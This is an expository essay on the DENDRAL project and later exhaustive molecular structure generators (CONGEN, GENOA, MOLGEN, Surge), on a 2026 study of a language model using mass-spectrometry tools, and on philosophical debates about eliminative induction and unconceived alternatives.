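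Some tests only work on a finished structure. The chance that a bond will break depends on the atoms around it, and a partial structure doesn't yet have all of them. Lindsay and colleagues explain that the theory of mass spectrometry was usually too weak to rule out a structure until it was complete. Ranking also has to come late, because it compares candidates with one another. Other tests were possible earlier but took too much effort to run on more than a few remaining candidates, especially if they required new laboratory work.

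### A session with CONGEN

The ketone rules worked for molecules without rings. For molecules with rings, the project built CONGEN, short for "constrained generator", which left most of the planning to the chemist. The chemist could use any kind of evidence, as long as they could translate it into statements about groups of atoms, rings or hydrogens.

Lindsay and colleagues print a session for C12H14O, which they chose as a simple illustration. The chemist started with ten facts and assumptions:

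| | Constraint | Where CONGEN used it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The formula is C12H14O. | At the start |
| C2 | A ring of five carbons includes a carbonyl group. | In superatom Z |
| C3 | The carbons next to the carbonyl group have three hydrogens in total. | In superatom Z |
| C4 | There are two carbon–carbon double bonds, whose carbons have four hydrogens in total. | In superatom V and during generation |
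| C5 | No two double bonds have just one single bond between them. | During generation |
| C6 | No carbon with a hydrogen lies between two carbon–carbon double bonds, or between one of them and the carbonyl group. | During generation and when expanding Z |
| C7 | Only two carbons have no hydrogens: one in the carbonyl group and one in a carbon–carbon double bond. | During generation and when expanding V |
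| C8 | There are no other double or triple bonds. | During generation |
| C9 | No ring has three or four atoms. | At every step |
| C10 | There are no methyl groups. | During generation |

The formula has six degrees of unsaturation. The three double bonds account for three of these, so the molecule must also have three rings, only one of which is known.

The chemist defined two superatoms. Z was the five-membered ring with its carbonyl group, and V was a pair of double-bonded carbons. One Z and two Vs use nine of the twelve carbons, so the generator had only six pieces to arrange: Z, two Vs and three single carbons. It found 18 arrangements that met the constraints it could check at this point.

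CONGEN then expanded Z into its atoms and applied the part of C6 that concerns the carbonyl group, which produced 29 structures. Finally, it expanded the two Vs, required exactly two carbons without hydrogens, and produced 47 complete molecules.

The number rose from 18 to 47, even though CONGEN applied more constraints at each step, because the 18 arrangements were incomplete. An arrangement might specify that Z bonds to a V and to a single carbon, but not which atoms of Z form those bonds. Three of the ring's carbons can bond to something outside the ring. One is next to the carbonyl group and the other two are farther away, so attaching the same piece to different carbons can give different molecules. A V also has two ends, which may have different neighbors.

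Each expansion therefore replaced a sketch with all the more detailed structures it could represent, except those that broke a constraint. In the printed record, when CONGEN expanded Z, some sketches produced nothing and others produced up to four structures. When it expanded the Vs, each of the 29 structures produced one to three more detailed ones. Some constraints could not have applied earlier. C6, for example, forbids a hydrogen on a carbon between a V and the carbonyl group, and CONGEN could not identify that carbon until it had expanded Z.

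All 47 candidates for C12H14O fit everything the chemist had entered, so the chemist needed more evidence to choose among them. A chemist could stop CONGEN partway, look at some of the structures, and add constraints if there were too many structures or if those examined revealed a mistake in the problem's description.

### Overlapping evidence and GENOA

CONGEN required that the chemist's substructures share no atoms, but chemists often didn't know whether the substructures overlapped. For example, one measurement might show a carbonyl group next to a CH2 group, and another might show a CH2 group next to a methyl group. The measurements may have detected the same CH2 group or two different ones. The chemist had to run each possibility as a separate problem or describe the evidence in smaller pieces that could not overlap.

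A later program, GENOA ("generation with overlapping atoms"), worked through the possible overlaps itself. It also accepted alternatives when either of two groups could explain a measurement. With several measurements like this, the combinations of alternatives and overlaps multiply quickly, and a chemist listing them by hand could easily miss one.

GENOA also let chemists inspect intermediate stages and rule out a whole class of solutions before the program finished building the structures in it. Djerassi used it to show how computers could help determine the structure of warburganal, a plant compound. *OMG* (Peironcely, Rojas-Chertó and colleagues, 2012) describes a later open-source generator that, unlike GENOA, cannot accept required substructures that overlap.

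### Predicting the spectrum

The last stage tested each finished candidate with a program called the PREDICTOR. This was a forward model, meaning that it predicted the data a given hypothesis would produce. Planning rules go in the opposite direction, from peaks to structures. Physical calculations of how molecules break cannot simply be run in reverse to identify an unknown molecule, but this isn't necessary if a generator supplies the candidates.

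The PREDICTOR used rules of the form "if the structure contains this group, these bonds break". It started with the charged but unbroken molecule and applied every rule that fit. It added the resulting fragments to a list and applied the rules to each one until it had processed the whole list or reached a step limit. The fragments' masses and estimated amounts formed the predicted spectrum.

Buchanan and colleagues report that the program predicted seven peaks for 4-octanone, all among the eight tallest in the real spectrum. For the other candidate, 2-methyl-4-heptanone, it predicted the same seven and another at mass 100. The real spectrum had no peak there, so the program rejected that candidate.

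In a similar run on 3-octanone, planning left three candidates, including the right one, but the program ranked 5-methyl-3-heptanone first because its predicted spectrum matched one more peak, at 72. The real spectrum of 3-octanone has a high peak at 72, and the planning rule that had identified this kind of ketone required one, but the PREDICTOR did not predict that peak for 3-octanone. The program contained separate versions of the theory for planning and prediction, and they were inconsistent about this peak.

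### How detailed should the theory be?

The project's simplest theory, the zero-order theory, assumed that every bond that can break will break, whatever its surroundings. This was nearly right for amino acids, the first compounds the project studied, but not for most others. The theory also required little enough computation to use while generating structures. In the 1968 program, if a single bond divided a structure into two pieces and neither piece's mass appeared in the spectrum, the generator could usually reject the structure. The program made exceptions for very small pieces.

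The half-order theory also lets most bonds break, but sets limits. Lindsay and colleagues list these typical ones:

- Double bonds, triple bonds and bonds in aromatic rings (especially stable rings such as benzene) do not break.
- A single cleavage breaks one or two bonds, and a complete process breaks no more than three.
- Two bonds to the same carbon do not both break, unless one of them is to a hydrogen.
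- At most two hydrogens move between fragments.

A program called MSRANK used this theory to score candidates by how much of the real spectrum they could explain. In its more refined version, the score of a structure S was

score(S) = Σ mᵢ × hᵢ × pᵢ(S)

The sum runs over the observed peaks. Each peak has mass mᵢ and height hᵢ, so heavy and tall peaks count most. The factor pᵢ(S) rates from 0 to 1 how plausibly structure S could produce that peak. It is lower for processes that need more steps or break more bonds, and zero if the theory allows no way to produce the peak. A structure's score rises for observed peaks it explains, but does not fall when predicted peaks fail to appear. This suits a theory that permits many more breaks than actually happen.

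Lindsay and colleagues tested the simple version, without plausibility values, on steroids that differ only in the position of one carbonyl group. There were 11 possible positions, and the team had spectra for ten of the compounds. The right structure got the top score for seven of the ten spectra, but in five of those seven it tied with two or three other structures. The program could generally tell which part of the molecule contained the carbonyl group, but not its exact position.

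Rules for a particular family of compounds did better. For five related compounds in the macrolide family of antibiotics, CONGEN generated isomers that kept the same large ring but had different attachments or a double bond in a different place. The table gives the number of isomers that explained each real spectrum equally well:

| Compound | Isomers generated | Left by the half-order theory | Left by rules for the family |
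|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Dehydro-methynolide | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Methynolide | 105 | 28 | 1 |
| Neomethynolide | 105 | 4 | 2 |
| Dihydro-methynolide | 105 | 27 | 5 |
| Dihydro-neomethynolide | 105 | 10 | 5 |

The half-order theory is useful for an unfamiliar compound because it doesn't require anyone to have studied similar ones. The family rules distinguish much better between closely related compounds, but chemists first had to derive them from known members of the family.

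### Why not repair a wrong candidate?

A program might start with one candidate structure, compare its predicted spectrum with the measured spectrum, and change the structure to reduce the difference. Repeating this might lead to the right molecule without generating a long list of candidates. Lindsay and colleagues briefly explored this approach, including hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes small changes that improve the match.

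It failed because they could find no rules for translating a difference between spectra into a correction to the structure. A very small change to a molecule can alter how it breaks and therefore change much of its spectrum. The two ketones above show the problem. 3-Octanone becomes 4-octanone if the oxygen moves over by one carbon. These are some of the peak heights that Buchanan and colleagues give for the two compounds, as percentages of the tallest peak:

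| Mass | 3-Octanone | 4-Octanone |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2 | 56 |
| 72 | 44 | 4 |
| 85 | 6 | 60 |
| 86 | 2 | 23 |
| 99 | 31 | 3 |

A chemist who knows how ketones break can explain these differences. But a program that only measured the overall match would have no reliable sign that it was getting closer to the answer, because a candidate one step away would fit badly and a more distant one might fit better. DENDRAL therefore had to generate the alternatives and predict a spectrum for each.

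## Did exhaustive listing help chemists, and do they still use it?

Buchs and colleagues tested DENDRAL's rules for amines on 91 spectra, along with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data for 37 of them, and the program's output included the correct structure every time. One of the compounds was tri-n-hexylamine, a nitrogen atom bonded to three straight six-carbon chains. Its formula has 2,156,010 isomers. The mass spectrum alone reduced these to 240, and adding NMR data left only the correct one.

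The perfect record probably overstates the rules' accuracy a little, because they had likely been fitted to some of the compounds in the trial. The team had chosen some peak-height cutoffs by looking at real spectra, and had added one rule because some smaller amines caused problems. Lindsay and colleagues later judged that the full system performed about as well as non-expert chemists, but only on families of compounds for which it had rules.

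### Checking published answers

CONGEN, which listed the structures that fit a chemist's own constraints, had a wider range. The Stanford group applied it to a few dozen research problems, including insect hormones, sterols from marine organisms, and compounds in the body fluids of patients with suspected metabolic disorders.

The group also used the generator to check other chemists' work. Lindsay and colleagues describe an informal study of about a dozen published papers, in which they entered the constraints each paper reported and looked for other structures that fit. The program often found some, but in all but one case further experimental data showed that the chemist's answer was right. In the exception, the chemist recognized a few of the program's alternatives as potentially correct and said he had overlooked them. This showed that he had not ruled out those alternatives, but not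 that his published structure was wrong.

Lindsay and colleagues suggested that chemists may have relied on knowledge that they didn't report, or that was hard to express in DENDRAL's constraint language. If so, the extra structures revealed gaps in the written arguments more than errors in the conclusions. A dozen papers are too few to estimate how often chemists get structures wrong. Lindsay and colleagues thought that routine checks before publication could make reports more accurate and complete, if computing was cheap enough.

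### Why few chemists adopted it

After more than 15 years of academic work, Stanford licensed the programs to a company that sold software to chemists. The project's members had hoped for wide use, but in 1993 they called DENDRAL's effect on organic chemistry "quite limited" and thought few chemists even knew the programs existed. A commercial version of GENOA, CONGEN's successor, was still on sale, but nobody had developed it further for years. Parts of the system sold better than the whole, especially the routines for finding a given group of atoms in a company's library of compounds.

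One reason they give is that the program's complete lists made an important contribution only when they contained perhaps a dozen to a hundred candidates. If there were only a handful, the chemist could probably have solved the problem without the program, and if there were a thousand or more, the problem was still almost unsolved. Experts wanted help with the largest problems, which were beyond the program, and could often solve the smaller ones with pencil and paper. For routine work, such as identifying a toxic substance in a medical laboratory, looking up the spectrum in a library was often enough.

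A chemist could have run the program repeatedly, adding new measurements each time to shorten the list. Lindsay and colleagues admit that they did not know why chemists did not adopt this approach. They point out that chemists can usually tell without a program when too many possibilities remain. Chemists then collect more data or make a plausible assumption, such as that the compound belongs to the same family as others from the same source. The program could have helped more by working out which measurement would remove the most candidates, but the project did only preliminary work on this.

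Their other guesses include the price, the time needed to learn the system, and chemists' only occasional need for the program, since they spend much of their time in the laboratory. They also suspected that chemists didn't see exhaustive generation as essential. The check of published papers gives some support to this last guess, because a complete list of alternatives will rarely change a chemist's answer if that answer is nearly always right.

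### MOLGEN and Surge

Mathematicians kept working on the generator. Kerber (2018), in *MOLGEN, a Generator for Structural Formulas*, traces the program to discussions with Harold Brown, who had worked on DENDRAL's labeling algorithm. Kerber's group in Germany, which specialized in the mathematics of symmetry, decided to write a generator that would run on a personal computer. The first version dates from 1987, and MOLGEN became the standard program in the field.

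MOLGEN began with DENDRAL's strategy of building molecules from simplified graphs, but later versions use a method called orderly generation. The program numbers the atoms and records the bonds between them in a table. A molecule has many such tables, one for each way of numbering its atoms, and the program treats the table that ranks highest in a dictionary-like order as canonical. It fills in tables in that order and abandons a partial table once it is clear that the result would not be canonical. This lets it avoid duplicates without storing the molecules already made.

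Chemists who want to identify a compound usually have many constraints and expect few solutions, so avoiding duplicates efficiently matters less to them. Meringer explains in *Structure Enumeration and Sampling* that this is why MOLGEN 4.0 no longer uses orderly generation. The program chooses each step to make the best use of the constraints, builds every molecule at least once, and removes duplicates by comparing canonical forms. Meringer reports that chemical and pharmaceutical companies used this version but seldom published their results.

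*Surge* (McKay, Yirik and Steinbeck, 2022) introduced a much faster open-source generator. It first lists the possible graphs without elements or multiple bonds, then assigns an element to each point, and finally decides which bonds are double or triple. For the formula of lysopine, C9H18N2O4, the first stage gives 534,493 graphs, the second about 3 billion labeled graphs, and the third 5,979,199,394 molecules. The early stages remove most of the symmetry, so the program has little to check in the third. By then, 98% of the labeled graphs have no symmetry left except swaps of atoms at the ends of branches.

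In its published tests, Surge generated between 7 and 22 million structures per second. These are three of the formulas, each with the name of a natural compound that has it:

| Compound | Formula | Isomers | Surge | MOLGEN 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantothenate | C9H17NO5 | 1,652,346,465 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Indoleacetamide | C10H10N2O | 13,290,477,420 | 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| Deoxyuridine | C9H12N2O5 | 1,795,817,811,706 | 50 hours | 162 days |

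The last two MOLGEN times are extrapolations, because the program stops after about 2.1 billion structures. *Development of an open-source software for isomer enumeration* compared three open-source generators, and Surge was also the fastest on every formula tested.

These programs also help confirm DENDRAL's lists. Kerber gives 217 isomers for C6H6, the same number DENDRAL's generator produced decades earlier, and McKay and colleagues report that Surge and MOLGEN agree on the number of isomers for their test formulas. The agreement depends on what counts as the same molecule. Chemists can draw the alternating double bonds of a benzene ring in two ways, and the first release of Surge counts the two drawings as different molecules if the atoms attached to the ring make the graphs differ. MOLGEN can remove such duplicates, so McKay and colleagues turned that option off for the comparison.

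Surge can also exclude chemically unlikely patterns, but such general rules don't shorten the list enough. The formula C12H13NO2 has 427 billion isomers, and 147 billion remain even if Surge excludes those in which any atom belongs to more than one ring of three or four atoms.

### Listing possible drugs

Jean-Louis Reymond's group at the University of Bern used exhaustive generation for a different purpose. Instead of identifying an unknown compound, they wanted to list small molecules that chemists might be able to make, and then search the list for new drugs. Their databases are called GDB, followed by the maximum number of atoms other than hydrogen:

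| Database | Molecules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDB-11 | 26.4 million | Enumerated |
| GDB-13 | 970 million | Enumerated |
| GDB-17 | 166 billion | Enumerated |
| GDB-20 | 32 trillion (estimate) | 12 billion sampled |

Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026), in *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence*, expected the number of molecules to grow at least tenfold with each additional atom unless they imposed further limits. They therefore restricted GDB-20 to fairly simple graphs, which reduced 5.9 billion graphs to 26.9 million, and also limited the permitted groups of atoms. They judged it impractical to list all of the estimated 32 trillion molecules that remained, so they trained neural networks on smaller molecules from the earlier databases and used the networks to generate a sample of about 0.04% of the estimated total. They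 found very few close relatives of known drugs in the sample, partly because it contains so little of the whole.

Even the enumerated databases are complete only under their own rules, which exclude, for example, many molecules with strained rings. *Complete Computational Exploration of Eight-Carbon Hydrocarbon Chemical Space* compares GDB-13 with a new list of small hydrocarbons made under looser rules. GDB-13 contains 1,966 of these hydrocarbons, and the new list is more than 16 times as long, even without the structures that calculations showed to be unstable. Looser rules don't necessarily make a list more useful, though. Bühlmann and Reymond (2020), in *ChEMBL-Likeness Score and Database GDBChEMBL*, note that most molecules in GDB-17 are already too complex for chemists to consider making.

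### What chemists use for mass spectra

Chemists usually start with a library search, which is quick but can only find compounds that someone has already measured. Kerber counted 33,537 possible structures for molecules of mass 100 with up to eight carbons, six nitrogens and four oxygens. A large database of known compounds contained 710 of them, and a standard spectral library had spectra for only 154.

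Complete generation can fill some of this gap. Kerber describes a study of polluted groundwater from Bitterfeld, Germany, that recorded 150 spectra. A library search identified 42 compounds. Structure generation confirmed 32 of those and tentatively identified 20 others that the search had missed. *Chemical graph generators* (Yirik and Steinbeck, 2021) reports renewed interest in such systems for metabolomics, the study of small molecules in living things.

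A complete list still has to be ranked, which is difficult with a mass spectrum alone. Kerber, Meringer and Rücker (2006), in *CASE via MS*, tested this with methyl pentanoate, C6H12O2. MOLGEN listed all 1,313 isomers in less than a tenth of a second. They then scored each isomer by how much of the real spectrum its predicted fragments could explain, and the correct structure came 16th. In a repeat with 100 randomly chosen compounds, the correct structure was on average 27% of the way down the list. The lists always included the correct structure, but the theory of fragmentation used to rank them was too weak to identify it.

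Many recent programs instead use neural networks to propose a limited number of likely structures. *FlowMS* (Nie and Gao, 2026) describes one that starts with the atoms in the formula and random bonds between them, then changes the bonds step by step, guided by the spectrum and by patterns it learned from 2.8 million molecules. Its first choice was correct for 9.15% of the spectra in a standard test set, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will ever propose the correct molecule.

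*GEMS* (Acikalin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by repairing wrong candidates, an approach that DENDRAL's builders had tried without success. GEMS uses a neural network to predict structural features of the unknown molecule from its spectrum, then compares them with a candidate's features, so a mismatch points to particular atoms and bonds. The search starts from up to five known isomers and changes a few bonds at a time.

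On the same test set, GEMS's first choice was correct for 29.64% of spectra, and the correct structure was in its top ten for 50.81%. Acikalin and colleagues removed the correct structure from the database of starting molecules, so GEMS had to construct it. They list three ways GEMS can fail: all the starting molecules may be too far from the correct structure, the search may drop the path to it, or the ranking may put another molecule first. In the first two cases, the correct structure never becomes a candidate.

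### A test on 100 spectra

In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (November 2026), Asher, Stienstra and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. An earlier Claude model had solved all 15 problems in a test with NMR data, and they wanted to know whether language models could do the same with mass spectra. The researchers all work for Matterworks, which developed one of the generators in the study, and own shares in the company.

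They chose 100 compounds in two groups of 50. The documented compounds each had a common name and at least 100 linked records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The undocumented compounds had no linked records and only a systematic chemical name. They paired each undocumented compound with a documented one of similar mass and number of spectral peaks. For each compound, the model received the spectrum and molecular formula and returned five ranked structures.

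Asher and colleagues then gave the model more tools. The first worked out which atoms each fragment could contain. The second was a forward model that predicted the spectrum of any structure the model proposed. The last was one of three learned generators: FRIGID, MS-GPT or the company's own LSM-GEN. The table shows how often the model's first choice was correct:

| Tools | Documented | Undocumented |
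|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% |
| Fragment formulas | 62% | 2% |
| Fragment formulas and forward model | 56% | 2% |
| Both, plus FRIGID | 68% | 12% |
| Both, plus MS-GPT | 86% | 26% |
| Both, plus LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% |

Without a generator, the language model identified one of the 50 undocumented compounds. LSM-GEN alone identified 32% of them, so the spectra contained enough information to identify more than one. Asher and colleagues conclude that the language model alone mostly recalls compounds described in its training data. The forward model did not help with undocumented compounds, because it could only test structures that the language model had already proposed.

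Most errors occurred because neither the model nor its tools ever proposed the true structure. In each setup, at most 14% of the errors were cases in which the model had the right structure available but did not rank it first. For the undocumented compounds, the results stayed close to the limit set by each generator's candidates:

| Generator | True structure among its candidates | Generator's first choice correct | Language model's first choice correct |
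|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| MS-GPT | 36% | 18% | 26% |
| LSM-GEN | 40% | 32% | 38% |

When a documented compound was missing from the candidate list, the language model could often name it from memory. It correctly named 20 compounds missing from FRIGID's candidates, 15 missing from MS-GPT's and 9 missing from LSM-GEN's. It did this for undocumented compounds only twice, both times with FRIGID. The model therefore helped mainly with compounds that chemists had already written about, which are also the ones a library search is most likely to find.

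The groups are small, so some of these differences are uncertain. The rise from 2% to 12% with FRIGID was from one compound to six, which was not statistically significant. LSM-GEN beat MS-GPT by only six compounds, and Asher and colleagues do not disclose how LSM-GEN works. Their commercial interest matters most for that comparison. The main result does not depend on their product, because the public generator MS-GPT also produced a large improvement.

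Documentation alone may not explain the gap between the groups. All three generators also did worse on undocumented compounds when they ran without the language model, by a factor of roughly two to four. Asher and colleagues suggest that the generators had trained on closer relatives of the documented compounds. The language model may also have seen some of the answers in another form, since the online database PubChem displays spectra for 31 of the 100 compounds. Without tools, the model identified 61% of those 31 compounds and 12% of the rest.

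The study shows that an incomplete list can cause most of the errors, but not that a complete list would give better results, because none of the generators was exhaustive. When a generator's candidates included the true structure of an undocumented compound, the language model ranked that structure first 67% to 95% of the time, but the generator had already selected those candidates to fit the spectrum. An exhaustive generator would also supply every other isomer, including many that fit almost as well.

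The forward model in the study needed about half a second per structure, so one copy would take about 28,000 years to test the 1.8 trillion isomers of deoxyuridine that Surge can list in 50 hours. A chemist would have to use constraints to exclude nearly all of them before testing, as DENDRAL did with its planning rules. But Kerber and colleagues warn that programs that infer such constraints from spectra make mistakes, and a wrong constraint removes the true structure from the list.

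## Is listing hypotheses a method of discovery?

DENDRAL's programs identified 4-octanone by excluding every other stable ring-free structure with its formula. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning eliminative induction, in which a scientist lists the possible explanations, refutes all but one, and accepts the one that remains.

Lindsay and colleagues use an older name, induction by enumeration, which they date to at least the 17th century. The name can mislead because philosophers usually use it to mean generalizing from examples, as when someone who has seen only black ravens concludes that all ravens are black.

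### The old objection

In its simplest form, the reasoning is a valid deduction. If A, B or C must be true, and A and B are false, then C is true. But in science the premises are usually uncertain. A chemist may wrongly reject a structure because the theory of how molecules break is imperfect, or the correct structure may be missing from the list.

A missing hypothesis matters more as the listed ones are eliminated. Suppose a scientist lists ten hypotheses, gives each a 9% chance, and leaves a 10% chance that the truth is something else. An experiment then refutes nine of the ten. If the tenth hypothesis and the unlisted possibilities fit the result equally well, their chances stay in the ratio 9 to 10. The tenth hypothesis is then 47% likely to be true, and the chance that the truth is not on the list has risen from 10% to 53%.

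The old objection to eliminative induction is that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes two well-known versions. John Stuart Mill wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes explain all the known phenomena about equally well, and that there are probably a thousand more which "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem applied the point to experiments that were supposed to decide between two theories. Refuting one of two contradictory theorems in geometry proves the other, but an experiment that refutes the theory that light is a swarm of projectiles does not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something else.

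Even a scientist who could describe all the possibilities might have infinitely many to eliminate. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others, so the scientist never narrows them down to one.

### Buchanan's reply

Bruce Buchanan trained as a philosopher before he joined DENDRAL. According to Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, the dominant view in his field at the time was Karl Popper's, that there is no logic of discovery. Such a logic would be a procedure for producing good hypotheses, as opposed to testing those that someone already has. Buchanan answered the objection in a 1979 report, *Steps Toward Mechanizing Discovery*. His argument runs as follows:

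1. In some problems, scientists can define the space of hypotheses by fixing a language in which to state them.
2. They also have criteria for rejecting a hypothesis in that space.
3. They have criteria for accepting one.
4. When these three conditions hold, discovery can consist of systematically excluding hypotheses, which a program can do.
5. Choosing the language is a separate problem, and scientists have to solve it.

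DENDRAL meets the conditions. Its language is the set of graphs that obey valence rules, and its constraints and predicted spectra supply the criteria for rejecting and accepting structures. A molecular formula also allows only finitely many structures, so every rejection shortens the list, whereas rejecting a curve still leaves infinitely many.

Buchanan's argument is consistent with the old objection, because he accepts that nobody can list every conceivable explanation and asks for a complete list only within a language that scientists have already chosen.

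The criteria for rejecting a hypothesis are often weaker than strict refutation. Lindsay and colleagues assumed that any piece of data might be flawed, so they did not keep or reject a hypothesis on the basis of one strict test. A scientist has to weigh all the evidence, including many partial and unproven ideas about how molecules behave. They contrast this approach with BACON, a family of programs that looked for laws in numerical data and relied more on exact agreement. When scientists weigh evidence this way, the surviving hypothesis is the best supported one on the list, but it may still be wrong.

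Buchanan accepted this. In a passage that Darden quotes, he replaced the traditional search for a method of formulating true hypotheses with a search for "heuristic methods that generate plausible explanations". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but can fail. Methods for testing hypotheses do not guarantee truth either, so it would be unfair to demand a guarantee only from methods of discovery. This is a reply to the possible objection that Buchanan changed the subject by no longer offering what Popper had denied.

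Buchanan (1983), in *Mechanizing the Search for Explanatory Hypotheses*, added that working programs are better evidence for rational discovery than the historical cases that earlier defenders such as Charles Peirce and Norwood Russell Hanson used. Other people can run a program to see what its method produces, whereas a historian can only argue that a scientist followed a method. He said that such programs often find plausible hypotheses but are not guaranteed to find the correct one.

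### Why English would make a poor generator

Most problems do not meet Buchanan's first condition. Lindsay and colleagues say that most applications have no complete, non-redundant generator, and that inventing one may take considerable intellectual effort.

They use English to show what can go wrong. A program could produce grammatical sentences one after another and treat each as a hypothesis. This would cover a huge range of subjects, but they give three reasons why it would work badly:

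- **There are too many sentences.** This is true even with a limit of fifty words. If grammar and vocabulary left only ten choices for each word, there would be 10^50 sentences of exactly fifty words.
- **The answer might be longer than the limit.** It might need 51 words, for example. If the program found no answer, a scientist could not conclude that there was none.
- **The obvious ways of generating sentences use only grammar.** The evidence that could narrow the list almost certainly concerns what the sentences mean.

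The third problem would prevent the early pruning that made DENDRAL practical. That pruning worked because chemists could state their constraints as graphs, in the same language as the hypotheses. A doctor who knows a disease is not infectious would want to skip every sentence that implies infection, but the first ten words may not show what the whole sentence will imply.

English also has many ways to state the same hypothesis and no canonical form, so the list would be full of duplicates.

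### Did the creative work come first?

If success depends so much on the choice of language, one could argue that the real discovery happened before the program started. Chemists came up with valence and the idea of drawing molecules as graphs. Lederberg then found a notation that gave each molecule one name, which made listing the molecules routine.

Lindsay and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They call the generator the central feature of the DENDRAL programs. People had supplied this part, and everything else depended on it. In 1993, Lindsay and colleagues wrote that there was no obvious way for any of the general designs for intelligent systems proposed at the time to learn to do the same work.

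Much ordinary science works within a fixed language. A chemist who identifies an unknown insect hormone has discovered something, even though the answer is another graph of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Lindsay and colleagues compare DENDRAL's generator with human language, in which people can combine a finite set of elements into new sentences. Similarly, a program with a fixed set of atoms and rules can produce a structure that no chemist has drawn.

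Lindsay and colleagues also cite Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued that science is mostly conservative and produces few new theoretical frameworks. This fits the view that scientists spend most of their time checking expectations within an existing theory. Lindsay and colleagues admit that, apart from the success of their programs, they have only anecdotal support for their general claims about discovery.

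Systematic search can also find hypotheses that experts miss. Darden reports that people tend to settle on one hypothesis before they have searched the alternatives properly. Her example is MECHEM, a program by Raul Valdes-Perez that found reaction pathways (the series of steps by which some chemicals turn into others) that chemists had missed. The DENDRAL project's Meta-DENDRAL program was organized similarly and looked for new rules about how molecules break, so the method can also produce small pieces of theory.

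These examples show that a program can make discoveries within a language that people have given it. They do not explain how people come up with the language, a question Buchanan deliberately left out. If "discovery" means only changes as large as the invention of structural chemistry, DENDRAL does not provide a method for it.

### Kyle Stanford's unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue that scientists regularly overlook serious alternatives. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

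Other philosophers had tried to show that every theory has a rival that makes exactly the same predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he found these attempts unconvincing because some of the proposed rivals were just skeptical fantasies, such as the idea that powerful beings manipulate all our experience. Others added an untestable claim to an existing theory that scientists can leave out, such as the claim that the whole universe is moving at some constant speed.

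Kyle Stanford's argument requires only rival theories that fit the evidence available at a particular time, though later evidence may distinguish them. His examples include theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern physics. While each earlier theory was dominant, the available evidence also supported the theories that would replace it. Stanford argues that scientists had not yet thought of these alternatives, rather than having ignored or dismissed them. Because this happened repeatedly in many fields, he concludes that today's scientists are probably missing well-supported alternatives too.

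As Konstantinou (2022) explains in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, Stanford's standard for reliable elimination requires only that scientists be reasonably certain they have considered all the likely or plausible hypotheses, not every conceivable one. Stanford accepts that people can often meet this standard, but he thinks scientists generally fail to meet it for fundamental theories about the parts of nature most remote from everyday experience. Modern theories may be better than the ones they replaced, but that would not show that modern scientists are better at thinking of alternatives.

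DENDRAL can list every structure within its space without anyone having to think of it first, because its generator follows rules that cover every permitted graph. When three chemists tried to list the 159 isomers of C6H8, each left out at least one, while the program listed them all.

The guarantee applies only if the true structure is in the chosen space, so the problem becomes how to choose that space. The first generator left out molecules with rings, and Lindsay and colleagues say that polymers, molecules made of long repeating chains, were outside the scope of CONGEN. Chemists knew about both kinds of molecule, so neither is an unconceived alternative. Kyle Stanford's argument concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of, such as atoms forming a molecule in a way that the current idea of a bond does not allow.

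Lindsay and colleagues object to incomplete generators because their users cannot say with certainty which hypotheses they have excluded. With a complete generator, a chemist can identify the valence rules and constraints that exclude hypotheses, and ask whether any of them might be wrong. Answering that question still takes imagination, because the chemist has to think of what a molecule could be if a rule did not hold.

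### How likely is an undiscovered rival?

Finnur Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that failing to find an alternative can be good evidence that none exists, depending on how likely scientists were to find one. His analysis covers serious rivals that conflict with an accepted theory and are equally well supported by the current evidence.

Take a group of theories and let *p* be the fraction that have no such rivals. Let *s* be the fraction of the remaining theories for which scientists have found a rival. If scientists have not found a rival to a theory in this group, the probability that it has none is

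P = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1))

Dellsén gives the example of *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9. Out of 100 theories, 20 have no rivals and 80 do. Scientists find rivals for 72 of the 80, leaving 8 with undiscovered rivals. That makes 28 theories with no known rival, and 20 of them really have none, so P is about 71%. If scientists had found rivals for only half of the 80, P would be about 33%.

Dellsén suggests four signs that *s* is high:

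- The subject does not require ideas that are very complicated or far from everyday thinking.
- Scientists are willing to consider alternatives to the accepted theory.
- The research community is large and skilled.
- Scientists have worked with the theory for a long time.

He argues that many current theories do better on these measures than the discarded theories in Kyle Stanford's examples, so past failures are weak evidence about the current ones. He does not try to calculate *s* for any real theory. For his argument, it is enough that *s* is higher now than it was then.

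This reply is more convincing for theories that are close to ordinary experience and that large communities have tested in many ways. But many skilled scientists can use a theory for a long time without finding a rival, as physicists did with Newtonian mechanics for about two centuries before they replaced it. Dellsén also names cosmology and subatomic physics as fields where unfamiliar concepts may make rivals hard to find, and Kyle Stanford worries most about fundamental theories of this kind.

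Dellsén's formula also describes what DENDRAL achieved, if a rival is any other structure that fits the data equally well. Within the space, a complete generator with a sound test finds every rival that exists, so *s* is 1 and the formula gives P = 1, however common rivals are. Outside the space, *s* again depends on human chemists.

### When a plausible conjecture is enough

Some discovery programs don't need a defined space of hypotheses. Lindsay and colleagues compare DENDRAL with AM and EURISKO, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM proposed concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics, and EURISKO extended the approach to other subjects. Both used many heuristics to find promising next steps from the ideas they already had. Lenat did not try to define all the hypotheses the programs might reach.

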